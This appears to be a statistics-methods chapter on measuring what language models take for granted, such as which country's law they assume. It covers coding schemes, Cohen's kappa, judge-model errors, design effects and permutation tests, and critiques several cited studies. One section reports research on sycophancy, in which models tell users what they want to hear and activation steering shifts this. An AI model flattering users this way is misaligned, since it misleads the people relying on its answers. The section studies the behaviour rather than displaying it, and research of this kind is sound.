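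Liu and colleagues provide evidence that multiple-choice questions can detect a pattern when there is one. They trained 11 versions of one base model on survey answers with different mixtures of Democratic and Republican majority opinions, and counted how often each version gave each party's majority answer. The Democratic share of these answers ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 across the versions. If every version had always picked the first option, the share would have been the same for all of them, since the questions did not change. The main finding was that training exaggerated whichever opinion was more common in the data, and this also held with other prompt templates.

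The researchers had deliberately trained these opinions into the models, so the opinions were probably stronger than most assumptions a chat assistant picks up by accident. The comparison also worked because every version answered the same questions in the same format. A bias that is the same in two conditions cancels when the analyst subtracts one rate from the other, even if it makes both rates wrong. Claims such as "American law appears more often in English than in Chinese" are therefore more reliable than claims about the exact rate in either language, as long as the format affects both languages equally.

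## Coding what an answer takes for granted

The estimate k/M requires counting the answers that take A for granted. Models write prose, so someone first has to decide whether each answer does. This step, called coding, can introduce errors that drawing more samples won't remove.

### Writing the categories first

An analyst who defines the categories after seeing the results can easily draw the boundaries where they favour the expected pattern. It is safer to read a small pilot sample, write the categories and the rules for borderline cases, and leave the pilot answers out of the final count. For the prompt about unemployment insurance, the categories might be these:

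| Category | What the answer does |
|---|---|
| American, unannounced | Describes American benefits as though they applied to everyone |
| American, announced | Gives American rules and states that it is assuming a user in the United States |
| Another country | Gives the rules of one other country |
| Several | Compares two or more countries |
| None stated | Gives general principles that fit no particular country |
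| Clarification | Asks where the user lives and gives no rules |
| Refused | Declines to answer, or answers something else |
| Missing | Is empty or cut off because of a technical failure |

The first two categories both count as assuming American law, but an announced assumption gives the user a chance to correct it.

Wang and Suresh used a coarser scheme, in which mentioning the IRS, the American tax agency, was enough to code an answer as American. The scheme has no category for clarifying questions about which country the user means. It also doesn't separate stated from unstated assumptions, so the 29.2% of answers coded as American may include some that were explicitly limited to the United States.

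Some answers fit two categories. For example, a model may ask where the user lives and then describe American benefits anyway. Coders should decide in advance how to classify such answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) studied how five models answer factual questions with a key detail removed. Under its rules, a reply that asked for the missing detail but also offered an answer counted as an answer.

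Coders shouldn't know which model wrote an answer or which system prompt it received, because they may see what they expect. Mixing the models' answers in random order also helps, since a coder's standards can drift over a long session. Some conditions can't be hidden. Wang and Suresh's annotator could see whether each answer was in English or Chinese, and the effect of language was the main finding.

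### Measuring agreement between coders

If a second person codes a random sample of the answers, the analyst can see how much the results depend on the coder. Suppose two people code the same 100 answers, using three categories for simplicity.

| | Coder 2: American | Coder 2: other country | Coder 2: uncommitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: American | 24 | 1 | 9 | 34 |
| Coder 1: other country | 1 | 7 | 2 | 10 |
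| Coder 1: uncommitted | 1 | 2 | 53 | 56 |
| Total | 26 | 10 | 64 | 100 |

They agree on 24 + 7 + 53 = 84 answers. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect if both coders assigned their categories at random, each in the same proportions as in the table. Here p_e = 0.34 × 0.26 + 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.56 × 0.64 = 0.457, so κ = (0.84 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457) = 0.71. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. On the customary scale, which *LAMUS* (2026) uses for its labelled American court opinions, 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". (Wang and Suresh's check on 150 answers gave 0.78.)

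Two coders can reach a respectable kappa and still report quite different results. Here the first coder would report that 34% of the answers are American, and the second 26%. Most of the gap comes from the nine answers that the first coded as American and the second as uncommitted. The analyst should read those nine, clarify the rule, and have both coders code a fresh sample.

Kappa also tends to be low when nearly all the answers fall into one category, because chance agreement is then high. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026), two people checked 18 decisions by an automatic grader. They agreed on 15 (83.3%), but kappa was only 0.341. The published figures imply that both approved 14 decisions, both rejected one, and one of them alone rejected the other three. The paper argues that kappa understates the agreement and also reports a version adjusted for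 uneven categories, which is 0.666. However, the two people agreed on only one of the four decisions that either of them rejected. If the rare category is the assumption under study, this poor agreement matters most, and publishing the full table lets readers see it.

Two coders can also agree and both be wrong. The two raters in Sadi and colleagues' study had a kappa of 0.853 on whether answers were correct. But both had been marking requests for clarification as wrong answers, against their own rules, including all 19 such requests in the sample they both coded. A later check changed 247 labels. Researchers can catch this kind of mistake, which kappa can't detect, by comparing the number of answers in each category with the number they would expect under the rules.

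### Refusals and uncommitted answers

Dropping uncommitted answers can make a minority pattern look nearly universal, as with the 29.2% and 95.9% from the jurisdiction audit. Sadi and colleagues had the models fill the blank in sentences such as "After the shift, the nurse said ___ was tired." They collected 300 answers per occupation and recorded the first pronoun in each.

| Occupation | She | He | They or no pronoun | Most common gendered pronoun, share of all answers | Same, share of gendered answers |
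|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 117 | 1 | 182 | 39% (she) | 99% |
| Engineer | 1 | 73 | 226 | 24% (he) | 99% |
| Doctor | 7 | 51 | 242 | 17% (he) | 88% |

The shares in the last column also reflect some models much more than others. Judging by the published rates, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Next wrote about 240 of the 310 gendered pronouns in the experiment, while Gemma 4 wrote about three. Sadi and colleagues say that a model that defaults to "they" still has the association but conceals it. Gemma 4 wrote too few gendered pronouns in its 240 answers to show whether it conceals the association or lacks it.

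Dropping uncommitted answers can reverse a comparison. Suppose one model gives 30 answers that assume American law, 10 that assume another country's law and 60 that are uncommitted, while a second model gives 50, 40 and 10 respectively. The second model assumes American law more often, in 50% of all its answers against 30% for the first, but among committed answers the first appears to do so more often, by 75% to 56%.

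Refusals belong in the denominator too, because a refusal is something the model did and it takes no country's law for granted. But when a technical failure leaves an answer missing, nobody knows what it would have been. If m of M answers are missing for this reason and k take A for granted, the rate lies between k/M and (k + m)/M. With 30 American answers and 5 missing ones out of 100, it is between 30% and 35%. Sadi and colleagues' raters recorded four empty replies, caused by a server error, as containing no safety warning. Sadi and colleagues later excluded these replies from the analysis.

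Automatic scoring can mishandle refusals. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) examined several tools for measuring bias, and most scored refusals as clean. One exception was HurtLex, a dictionary of hurtful words. The software split "I can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" was in the dictionary, so every refusal counted as hurtful language. On one type of content, including refusals moved the paper's ratio of bias scores from 0.79 to 1.18, which reversed the direction of the apparent bias. Correcting that dictionary entry brought the ratio back to 0.77.

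### Why judge models are a special risk

Coding thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers often give the job to a judge model. But the judge may make the same assumption as the model whose answers it is coding. A judge that defaults to American law could read "contact your state unemployment office" as general advice and code the answer as uncommitted to any country.

Let Se be the share of American answers that the judge catches, and Sp the share of other answers that it correctly leaves alone. If the true rate is θ, the judge will report, on average,

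Se · θ + (1 − Sp) · (1 − θ).

Suppose 30 of 100 answers assume American law, 18 by naming the United States and 12 only by implication. If the judge detects all 18 explicit cases but only 3 of the 12 implicit ones, with no false positives, the measured rate is 21% instead of 30%.

A format bias that adds the same amount to two rates cancels when they are compared, but equal judge errors shrink the difference. They multiply it by the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, which preserves its direction as long as the judge does better than chance. Unequal errors can create a difference where none exists. If English and Chinese-language answers each assume one country's law 30% of the time, but the judge detects 70% of the English cases and 95% of the Chinese ones, with no false positives, it will report 21% and 28.5%.

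Wang and Suresh avoided judge models because a judge's institutional defaults could reintroduce the bias they were studying. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured a similar problem on multiple-choice questions. Judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer or family, because each judge accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. An unstated assumption may be harder to catch than a wrong answer, since nothing in the text draws attention to it.

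### How the choice of judge changes conclusions

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often labels from a model lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. The study used 37 labelling tasks from 21 social-science datasets. One task was to decide whether a sentence from a British party manifesto was economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

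The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test with the human labels and again with each set of model labels. They counted a model-based conclusion as wrong if the model labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, failed to show one that the human labels did, or showed one in the opposite direction.

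The error rate, with equal weight given to hypotheses with and without a real difference, was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. GPT-4o found a false difference in 26.3% of the cases without a real one and missed 31.7% of the real differences. Randomly assigned labels produced false differences in only 8.0% of cases but failed to reveal 93.0% of the real ones. The models' labels were informative, but their errors differed systematically between the groups being compared, which is how false differences arise.

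On one task, even labels with an accuracy score of 0.96 out of 1 (weighted F1) led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time. Agreement between human coders didn't predict which tasks would be safe to give to a model.

For 94.4% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, at least one of the many combinations of model and prompt produced a false one. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered that to 69.7%. No style of prompt reduced errors much, since including examples or more detail accounted for well under 1% of the explained variation in errors. An analyst should therefore choose the judge and its prompt before seeing any results, and also report the results from other reasonable choices.

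These error rates are measured against results from human labels, which are also estimates. Two careful teams of human coders might also reach different conclusions when a difference is close to the significance threshold. Baumann and colleagues found the highest error rates near that threshold, but they also found substantial error rates for clear effects. The 31% figure may not apply to a current judge model coding the jurisdiction an answer assumes, because the newest models in the study date from 2025 and the tasks concerned things like topic and stance rather than unstated assumptions.

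### Checking the judge

The most dependable check is for people to code a random subset. The analyst can then use the subset to correct the judge's result:

θ̂ = (judge's rate on all answers) + (human rate − judge's rate on the subset).

Suppose the judge codes 21% of 5,000 answers as American. In a random subset of 200, people code 60 answers as American, and the judge codes 42 of those 60 and no others. The judge's share is 9 percentage points too low in the subset, so the corrected estimate for all 5,000 is 30%. If the answers were independent, the standard error of this estimate would be about 2.1 points, compared with 3.2 points using the 200 human labels alone.

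That gain depends on the judge usually being right. Baumann and colleagues found that more elaborate corrections of this type reduced false positives but missed more real differences. Using 1,000 human labels and no model labels gave the best result on average, with an overall error rate of about 20%. Even 100 human labels kept the false positive rate to around 10%, while mixing human and model labels without a correction gave rates of 30% to 38%.

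Using judges from several developers is cheaper, but it helps less than the number of judges suggests, because they tend to make errors on the same items. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated between frontier models from different developers as between three Gemini models.

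*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine judges on a panel were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The experiment did not involve coding assumptions, but it shows that a unanimous panel can be wrong surprisingly often. Disagreement between judges is still useful for finding answers that a person should read.

A third check is to plant answers with known labels among the real ones. To test for implied assumptions, an analyst could write 50 answers that rely on American law without naming the country, and 50 that assume no particular country. If the judge codes 35 of the first 50 as American, it catches an estimated 70% of such cases, give or take 13 points.

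Planted answers may be easier to classify than real ones, so they work best alongside human coding. Human coders can also share the model's assumptions. An American coder, for example, may think advice to contact a state office applies anywhere, which is a good reason to include coders from other countries.

### Asking the model what it assumes

Researchers can also ask a model to state its assumptions. This is a separate method from coding ordinary answers, because the statement is a sampled answer to a different prompt. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* examined whether such statements help explain why models give answers that users want to hear.

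The researchers elicited the statements with two prompts. In one, they asked for three possible descriptions of the user, each with a probability. In the other, they asked for scores from 0 to 1 on nine points, such as whether the user was right or was seeking emotional support. On questions about personal advice and conflicts, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the open-ended descriptions, appearing in 12–16% of them.

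Three annotators scored 90 of the prompts on the same nine points. The three strongest models matched them moderately well, with an average AUC of about 0.72. When the annotators rated one prompt higher than another, a model's scores put the two in the same order about 72% of the time. The comparison tests whether the statements are a sensible reading of the user, but not whether a model's ordinary answers depend on them.

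#### Tests on behaviour and internal activations

To test that, the researchers trained linear probes, which are simple formulas, to predict the stated scores from two Llama models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. They then shifted the activations in the direction each probe had found and examined the answers.

Strengthening the directions for assumptions such as "the user is seeking emotional support" made the answers more validating, and weakening them made the answers less validating. These changes had only a small effect on how readily the models accepted a user's flawed premises, and weak, inconsistent effects on how readily they agreed with wrong answers to trivia questions. Steering towards "the user wants objectivity" made answers less direct, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

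The experiment is good evidence that those directions influence sycophancy, but weaker evidence that they represent the model's own assumptions. Many of the probes used a Llama model's activations to predict scores stated by GPT-4o or Gemini, and a direction that tracks how emotional a message sounds could also predict those scores. The researchers don't claim that the statements are beliefs.

They suggest that models make these assumptions because they learned from conversations between people, who want more reassurance from each other than from an AI. For one set of messages, annotators expected emotional support or reassurance in 94% of their responses when the listener was human, compared with 58% when it was an AI. But the two groups answered different questions. One judged what the writer was seeking, while the other imagined asking an AI and said what they would expect from it. A second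 task that asked both groups about the writer's intent had a similar result, with annotators expecting more information and practical help from AI. Neither task tests whether the training data caused the assumption.

Asking can also change the behaviour under study. When the models stated their scores before answering, the answers could become more sycophantic than usual. The stated scores and the ordinary answers should therefore come from separate conversations.

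#### How often models volunteer an assumption

Models seldom make an assumption explicit unprompted. Sadi and colleagues removed a key detail from each of 142 factual questions and gave the questions to five models. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Of the 710 responses, 239 were requests for clarification or refusals and 471 were attempted answers. Only 27 of the attempted answers (5.7%) specified the assumed subject of the question or noted that something was missing.

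The researchers found the 27 by searching for set phrases, so they may have missed some that were worded unusually. The system prompt also asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged explanations. Even so, the model answered 444 of the 710 prompts (63%) without any detected sign that it had filled a gap. Coders who look only for announced assumptions would miss nearly all such cases.

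## Counting the independent evidence

Suppose an analyst samples 25 answers to each of 40 legal prompts, codes them all correctly, and finds that 700 of the 1,000 assume American law. The textbook standard error of a percentage (the typical distance between the estimate and the true value) is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or 1.4 points. But this formula requires 1,000 independent answers. Answers sampled in fresh conversations are independent once the prompt is fixed, but all 25 answers about income tax share that prompt's p(x). If the model nearly always gives American rules on income tax, the second such answer adds almost no information about θ beyond the first.

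### The design effect

Take J prompts, chosen at random from the population, with K draws each. The estimate θ̂ is the average of the J observed rates, and it has two sources of error. The first is that prompts differ. If p(x) has variance σ_b² across the population, averaging over J prompts leaves an error variance of σ_b²/J. The second is luck in the draws, which has variance p(x)(1 − p(x)) for a given prompt. If σ_w² is the average of that quantity over the population, averaging over all JK draws leaves σ_w²/(JK). The total is

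Var(θ̂) = σ_b²/J + σ_w²/(JK).

More draws per prompt shrink only the second term. The intraclass correlation, ρ = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²), shows how much that matters. Since each answer either takes A for granted or doesn't, the two variances add up to θ(1 − θ). Replacing σ_b² with ρθ(1 − θ) and σ_w² with (1 − ρ)θ(1 − θ) gives

Var(θ̂) = [θ(1 − θ)/(JK)] × [1 + (K − 1)ρ].

The first bracket is the textbook variance. The second is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. Dividing JK by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

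With θ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.5, 40 prompts with 25 answers each have a design effect of 1 + 24 × 0.5 = 13, so the 1,000 answers are worth about 77 independent ones. The standard error is 5.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 60% to 80%, whereas the textbook formula gives 67% to 73%. The table shows other ways to divide 1,000 answers among prompts.

| Prompts × draws | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) |
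|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 100 | 50.5 | 20 | 10.3 |
| 40 × 25 | 13 | 77 | 5.2 |
| 200 × 5 | 3 | 333 | 2.5 |
| 500 × 2 | 1.5 | 667 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 × 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 |

Even unlimited draws from the same 40 prompts would only lower the standard error from 5.2 to 5.1 points, because the effective sample size can't exceed J/ρ, which is 80 here.

One draw per prompt gives the smallest error if answers are the only cost. Prompts also take work to write and check. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derive the number of draws that gives the most precision for a fixed budget:

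K* = √(σ_w² c_p / (σ_b² c_a)),

where c_p is the cost of a prompt and c_a the cost of an answer. In the example the two variances are equal, so if a new prompt costs as much as 25 answers, the best choice is five draws per prompt.

### How much repeats add in practice

An analyst can estimate ρ from any study with at least two draws per prompt. For each prompt with observed rate p̂, compute p̂(1 − p̂) × K/(K − 1). The average over prompts estimates σ_w². Subtracting 1/K of that from the variance of the observed rates estimates σ_b². In the earlier example with three prompts and ten draws each, the row where the model assumed A on two prompts and never on the third gives ρ = 1, so its 30 answers are worth three. The row with 7, 7 and 6 gives a slightly negative σ_b², which analysts usually set to zero, so its 30 answers are worth 30. (Three prompts are far too few to trust either figure.)

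Published correlations vary widely. Zhou and colleagues had 16 models solve 99 programming problems five times each under each of two prompt templates. The correlation between runs of the same problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across models, with a median of 0.744. At the median, five runs are worth about 1.3 independent ones. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Compared with a single run, unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%.

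Repeated ratings by a judge model can add even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings, depending on the model and prompt. At temperature zero, σ_w² is close to zero, so repeats add almost no information. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, ran each of its 225 scenarios 30 times at temperature zero. It notes that counting the 6,750 runs as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

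*Who Gets Named* (2026), which examined when models name individual people in their answers, found a lower correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, the design effect was still 5.90, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones.

None of these studies measured which country's law a model assumes, so their correlations can't replace a pilot. The programming results also come from sampling at a temperature of 0.3, on a set with many problems that a model solved either every time or never. A higher temperature, or more prompts with p(x) near one half, would make repeats more useful. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem. Estimating the correlation requires only two draws per prompt.

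### These prompts or all such prompts

The standard error of 5.2 points applies to a claim about the population of prompts. If the analyst only wants the average rate on those 40 prompts, differences between prompts add no error, so the variance is σ_w²/(JK) and the standard error is 1.0 point. The textbook figure of 1.4 points is wrong for both claims.

Zhou and colleagues found the same in their data. For the median model, the textbook interval was about half the right width for new problems and twice the right width for the 99 problems tested. With intervals suited to new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on their leaderboard were too close to tell apart.

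Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 800-3. They separate benchmark accuracy, a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its accuracy on all questions of that kind. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. θ is the same type of quantity as generalized accuracy.

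The prompts may not be independent either. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that test authors often produce prompts from a few templates and families of paraphrases. Suppose 200 prompts, each sampled once, cover 20 topics with ten prompts per topic, and answers within a topic have a correlation of 0.4. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.6, so the 200 answers carry about as much information as 43 independent ones, and the unit to count is the topic rather than the prompt.

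The same paper describes a safety disclosure that counted failures by prompt but counted answers individually. The testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported failures on 4 prompts. The exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% applies to the share of prompts with a failure, but users experience a failure rate per response. An assumption study could make the same mistake by counting every prompt on which A appears at least once. If p(x) is 0.1 on every prompt, A will appear at least once in five draws on about 41% of them, and that share will rise with more draws even though the model hasn't changed.

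### An old error in psychology

Psychologists dealt with this problem long before language models existed. Suppose 50 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and recognise the nouns faster. If a few of the nouns are very common, everyone will be fast on them. Testing another 500 people would make the result look more certain, but it would still concern the same 20 nouns. In 1973 Herbert Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. The analyst treats the words as fixed, as if they were the only words of interest, but draws a conclusion about nouns in general. In a study of a model's assumptions, the prompts correspond to the words and the repeated draws to the participants.

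Clark's remedy combined two test statistics. F₁ measures the difference against variation between participants, and F₂ measures it against variation between words. The combination,

min F′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂),

is large only if both are large. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments in which there was no real difference. In extreme cases, F₁ or F₂ alone gave at least ten times as many false positives as intended. Min F′ avoided this, but it was too cautious when the words varied little.

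Social psychologists made the same mistake with photographs. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), Judd, Westfall and Kenny discuss experiments in which researchers show participants photographs of particular African American and white people, then draw conclusions about attitudes to the two groups. Analysts seldom accounted for the choice of photographs. The paper proposes a mixed-effects model, which treats both the participants and the photographs as samples from larger populations.

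### Calculating the interval

The simplest correct method reduces each prompt to one number, its observed rate. If s is the standard deviation of the J rates, the standard error of their mean is s/√J. The analyst doesn't need to estimate ρ, because the spread of the observed rates already includes both differences between prompts and random variation from sampling. If several prompts belong to one topic, the analyst averages their rates first and uses one number per topic.

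A cluster bootstrap, which Wang and Suresh used for the jurisdiction audit, also gives a confidence interval for more complicated statistics, such as a ratio of two rates. The analyst draws J prompts at random from the J in the study, allowing repeats, keeps all the answers to each prompt drawn, and recalculates the statistic. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

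The bootstrap is unreliable with few prompts. For the three prompts with 7, 7 and 6 answers out of ten, it gives an interval of 60% to 70%, which is too narrow, since even 30 fully independent answers would have a standard error of 8.6 points. For the three with 10, 10 and 0, it gives 0% to 100%.

The bootstrap and the design effect can also lead to different conclusions. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) compared two groups among 360 runs on 36 facts, with ten runs per fact. The correlation between runs on the same fact was 0.077, which gives a design effect of 1.69. The interval for the difference between the groups included zero when calculated with the design effect, but not when calculated with the bootstrap. The paper prefers the bootstrap because it resamples the statistic actually calculated, whereas the design effect is a rule of thumb. That is a good reason, but the analyst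 should choose the method before seeing the results, and a difference whose interval excludes zero under only one method is weak evidence.

Correcting for clusters barely changes the standard error when the data has no clusters. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, users hardly ever enter the same prompt twice. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that allowing for correlation within prompts left the median standard error for these votes unchanged to three decimal places.

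#### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model describes the rate on each prompt directly. For wording j of question i, it might be

log[p_ij / (1 − p_ij)] = β₀ + a_i + b_ij,

where a_i and b_ij are random departures for the question and the wording. The log-odds on the left keep every probability between 0 and 1. The analyst can add terms for language, system prompt or topic, and the fitted model reports how much variance lies at each level.

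Keller and colleagues fitted models of this family to the answers of 22 language models on three benchmarks. The intervals for generalized accuracy were narrower than those from simple averages, but required more assumptions about the data. The variance estimates also revealed a difference between two sets of reasoning questions on which the tested models scored about 83% on average, according to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work. On one set, about penguins in a table, results were fairly consistent for each question and differed more between questions. On the other, about logical fallacies, results varied more from one attempt at a question to the next.

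The intercept β₀ gives the rate on a typical prompt, which differs from θ when prompts vary a lot. If β₀ is 2 and the departures have a standard deviation of 3, the typical prompt has a rate of 88%, but the average over all prompts is about 72%. To estimate θ, the analyst has to convert the log-odds to probabilities before averaging. A model that compares two conditions should also let the size of the difference vary between prompts, since leaving that out can bring back the false positives.

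### Comparing two conditions

Many questions concern a difference between two conditions, such as whether a system prompt makes American answers more common. Using the same prompts in both conditions makes the estimate of the difference much more precise, because whatever makes a prompt likely to get American answers is mostly present in both and cancels out. Suppose each condition has 40 prompts with 25 draws each, as before, and the prompts' true rates in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.9. The standard error of the difference is then 2.7 points, compared with 7.4 points if each condition uses a different set of 40 prompts.

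Applying the design effect to a comparison on shared prompts would therefore be a mistake, as *Who Gets Named* points out for models that all answered the same prompts. The study instead shuffled the outcomes among the models within each prompt 20,000 times to see how often chance produced differences as large as the observed ones. It did use the design effect to compare different sets of prompts, but calculated the correlation separately in each set, since a real difference between the sets would otherwise count as variation between prompts.

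#### A test for different wordings

Sometimes the two conditions can't share their wording. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) studied simulated market research, in which a model plays many shoppers deciding whether to buy a product. A language model wrote 50 paraphrases of a customer's request for sneakers and 25 of a request for boots. Ten models played 100 shoppers and answered "Yes" or "No" to every paraphrase 20 times at temperature 1.

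A common way to analyse such data is the sign test, which counts how many shoppers said yes more often to one message than to the other and checks whether the split is more uneven than coin flips would produce. To measure its false positives, Helm and Priebe split the sneaker paraphrases into two groups and compared them. At a nominal rate of 5%, they report false positive rates above 80% in the worst settings. For individual models with 50 shoppers, the rates were 31% to 72%, excluding one model that always said yes. The shoppers all read the same paraphrases, so an appealing one pushed most of them in the same direction, and adding shoppers made the problem worse.

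Their alternative treats the paraphrase as the unit:

1. Pair each paraphrase of message A with one of message B. For each pair, average the difference in "yes" rates over all shoppers and repeats.
2. Average these differences to get T.
3. Flip the sign of each pair's difference at random and recalculate the average. Do this many times.
4. The p-value is the share of recalculated averages at least as far from zero as T.

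If the messages don't differ, each pair's difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so the flipped averages show what chance would produce. In the sneaker comparison, this test gave false positive rates between 0% and 8%.

The theory in the paper has a flaw. In the printed model, the log-odds of a "yes" from shopper i to paraphrase j are

message A: logit(p_i) + u_j + ε_ij

message B: logit(p_i) + β₁ + u_j + ε_ij,

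where u_j is the wording effect that all shoppers share. Both messages contain the same u_j and ε_ij. When β₁ is zero, the two probabilities are therefore identical, and only the luck of the draws separates the observed rates. That luck is independent between shoppers, so the sign test would work properly once ties are left out. The paper's proof that the sign test fails does not follow from this model.

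The real experiment did not have this structure, because the two groups of sneaker requests used different paraphrases. The statistical model should therefore give each message its own wording effect. The difference between the two effects then does not cancel and affects all shoppers together, so the sign test fails, as it does in the data. The sign-flip test is still valid under this corrected model. Some of the wording effect may also be a real change of product, since the sneaker list includes requests for "running shoes" and "athletic footwear".

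A second problem is that the test needs at least six pairs to reach a p-value below 0.05, however many shoppers or repeats there are. With m pairs there are 2^m possible sign patterns, and both the observed pattern and its mirror image always count as extreme, so the smallest exact two-sided p-value is 2/2^m. That is 0.0625 for five pairs and 0.031 for six. This limit contradicts the paper's theorem that, for any fixed number of pairs, adding shoppers raises the chance of detecting a real difference towards 100%.

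Yet the paper reports significant results with five pairs. The table gives the share of 50-shopper samples in which the test detected a difference between sneakers and boots.

| Model | 5 pairs, 5 repeats | 5 pairs, 20 repeats | 20 pairs, 5 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3B | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Mistral 8B | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| Mistral 14B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
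| Qwen3 32B | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.90 |

Using random sign patterns instead of all 32 can push an estimated p-value below 0.05 by chance. But with 1,000 random patterns and a true p-value of 0.0625, the estimate would fall below 0.05 only about 6% of the time, which is too rare to explain a detection rate of 0.67. The figures in the first two columns can't have come from the exact test as printed.

The advice to prefer paraphrases over repeats still holds despite these objections. Quadrupling the repeats had almost no effect for these models, as expected from the variance formula when wording effects are large. Some of the gain from using 20 pairs may come from avoiding the limit on the p-value, so the table is probably a poor guide to the size of the gain.

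### Errors from judges and shared wordings

The formula for J prompts and K draws leaves out two choices that affect every answer. The analyst may use the same few instruction templates for all questions, and the same judge model to code all the answers. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* includes them in a framework that its author, Solomon Messing, calls total evaluation error. It writes each score as an overall mean plus separate effects for the item, the prompt wording, the temperature and the model or judge, plus their pairwise interactions and noise. At one temperature, and leaving out the smaller terms, the variance of the average is

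σ_item²/N + σ_wording²/V + σ_judge²/C + σ_item×wording²/(NV) + σ_item×judge²/(NC) + σ_wording×judge²/(VC) + σ_repeat²/(NVCR),

for N items, V wordings, C judges and R repeats of each combination.

Adding items doesn't shrink the second, third or sixth term. With one template and one judge, the reported interval keeps narrowing while those errors stay the same size. In a simulation with Chatbot Arena data, a nominal 95% interval from a single judge and wording performed reasonably well with 100 comparisons but contained the target only 78% of the time with 2,000. In two applications, on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

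The largest source of error depended on the task. In the safety application, three judge models decided whether 141 chatbot responses were safe. Differences between judges contributed 43.8% of the variance of the average, disagreements between judges over particular items another 16.7%, and differences between items 20.8%. The wording of the judges' instructions contributed less than 0.5% by itself, but its interaction with the choice of judge added 12.4%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many judgments. Keeping three judges but increasing to five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5% and require 120 times the original number of judgments.

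Messing also analysed the multiple-choice test MMLU, which has an answer key and so needs no judge. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, while all the terms involving prompt wording together accounted for only 2.7%.

That 2.7% depends on which wordings count. Messing left out a fifth wording, which didn't ask for a letter as the answer, because many of the responses to it were cut off. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the share due to wording to 70%. Excluding it was reasonable, since it broke the rule that all variants must keep the same answer format, but the 2.7% therefore applies only to wordings that passed a strict filter. These wordings were also instructions to a judge or around an exam question, so the result is weak evidence about how users' phrasing affects which country a model assumes.

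#### Comparing shares across studies

In Haase and colleagues' experiment on creative ideas, prompts explained 36.4% of the variance in originality. This result is not directly comparable with the MMLU result, though it seems to contradict it. Four of the ten prompts made minor changes such as rewording and spelling errors, but others used strategies such as a creative persona and step-by-step reasoning, which ought to change the ideas. All ten asked for uses for a plastic bottle, so the experiment had no variation between questions. The shares also describe single answers, whereas Messing's describe the average of many. Repeated draws from the same model and prompt accounted for 10.6% of the variance in originality and 33.7% in the number of ideas, and little of that would remain after averaging 100 draws.

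Haase and colleagues give a 95% interval of 35.8% to 37.1% for the share due to prompts, which is far too narrow for a claim about prompts in general. They resampled answers within each combination of model and prompt, so the same ten prompts and twelve models appeared every time. A variance estimated from ten randomly chosen prompts would typically be off by nearly half its value. They warn against the fixed-effect fallacy and avoid it in their treatment of single answers, but their interval still treats the ten prompts as fixed.

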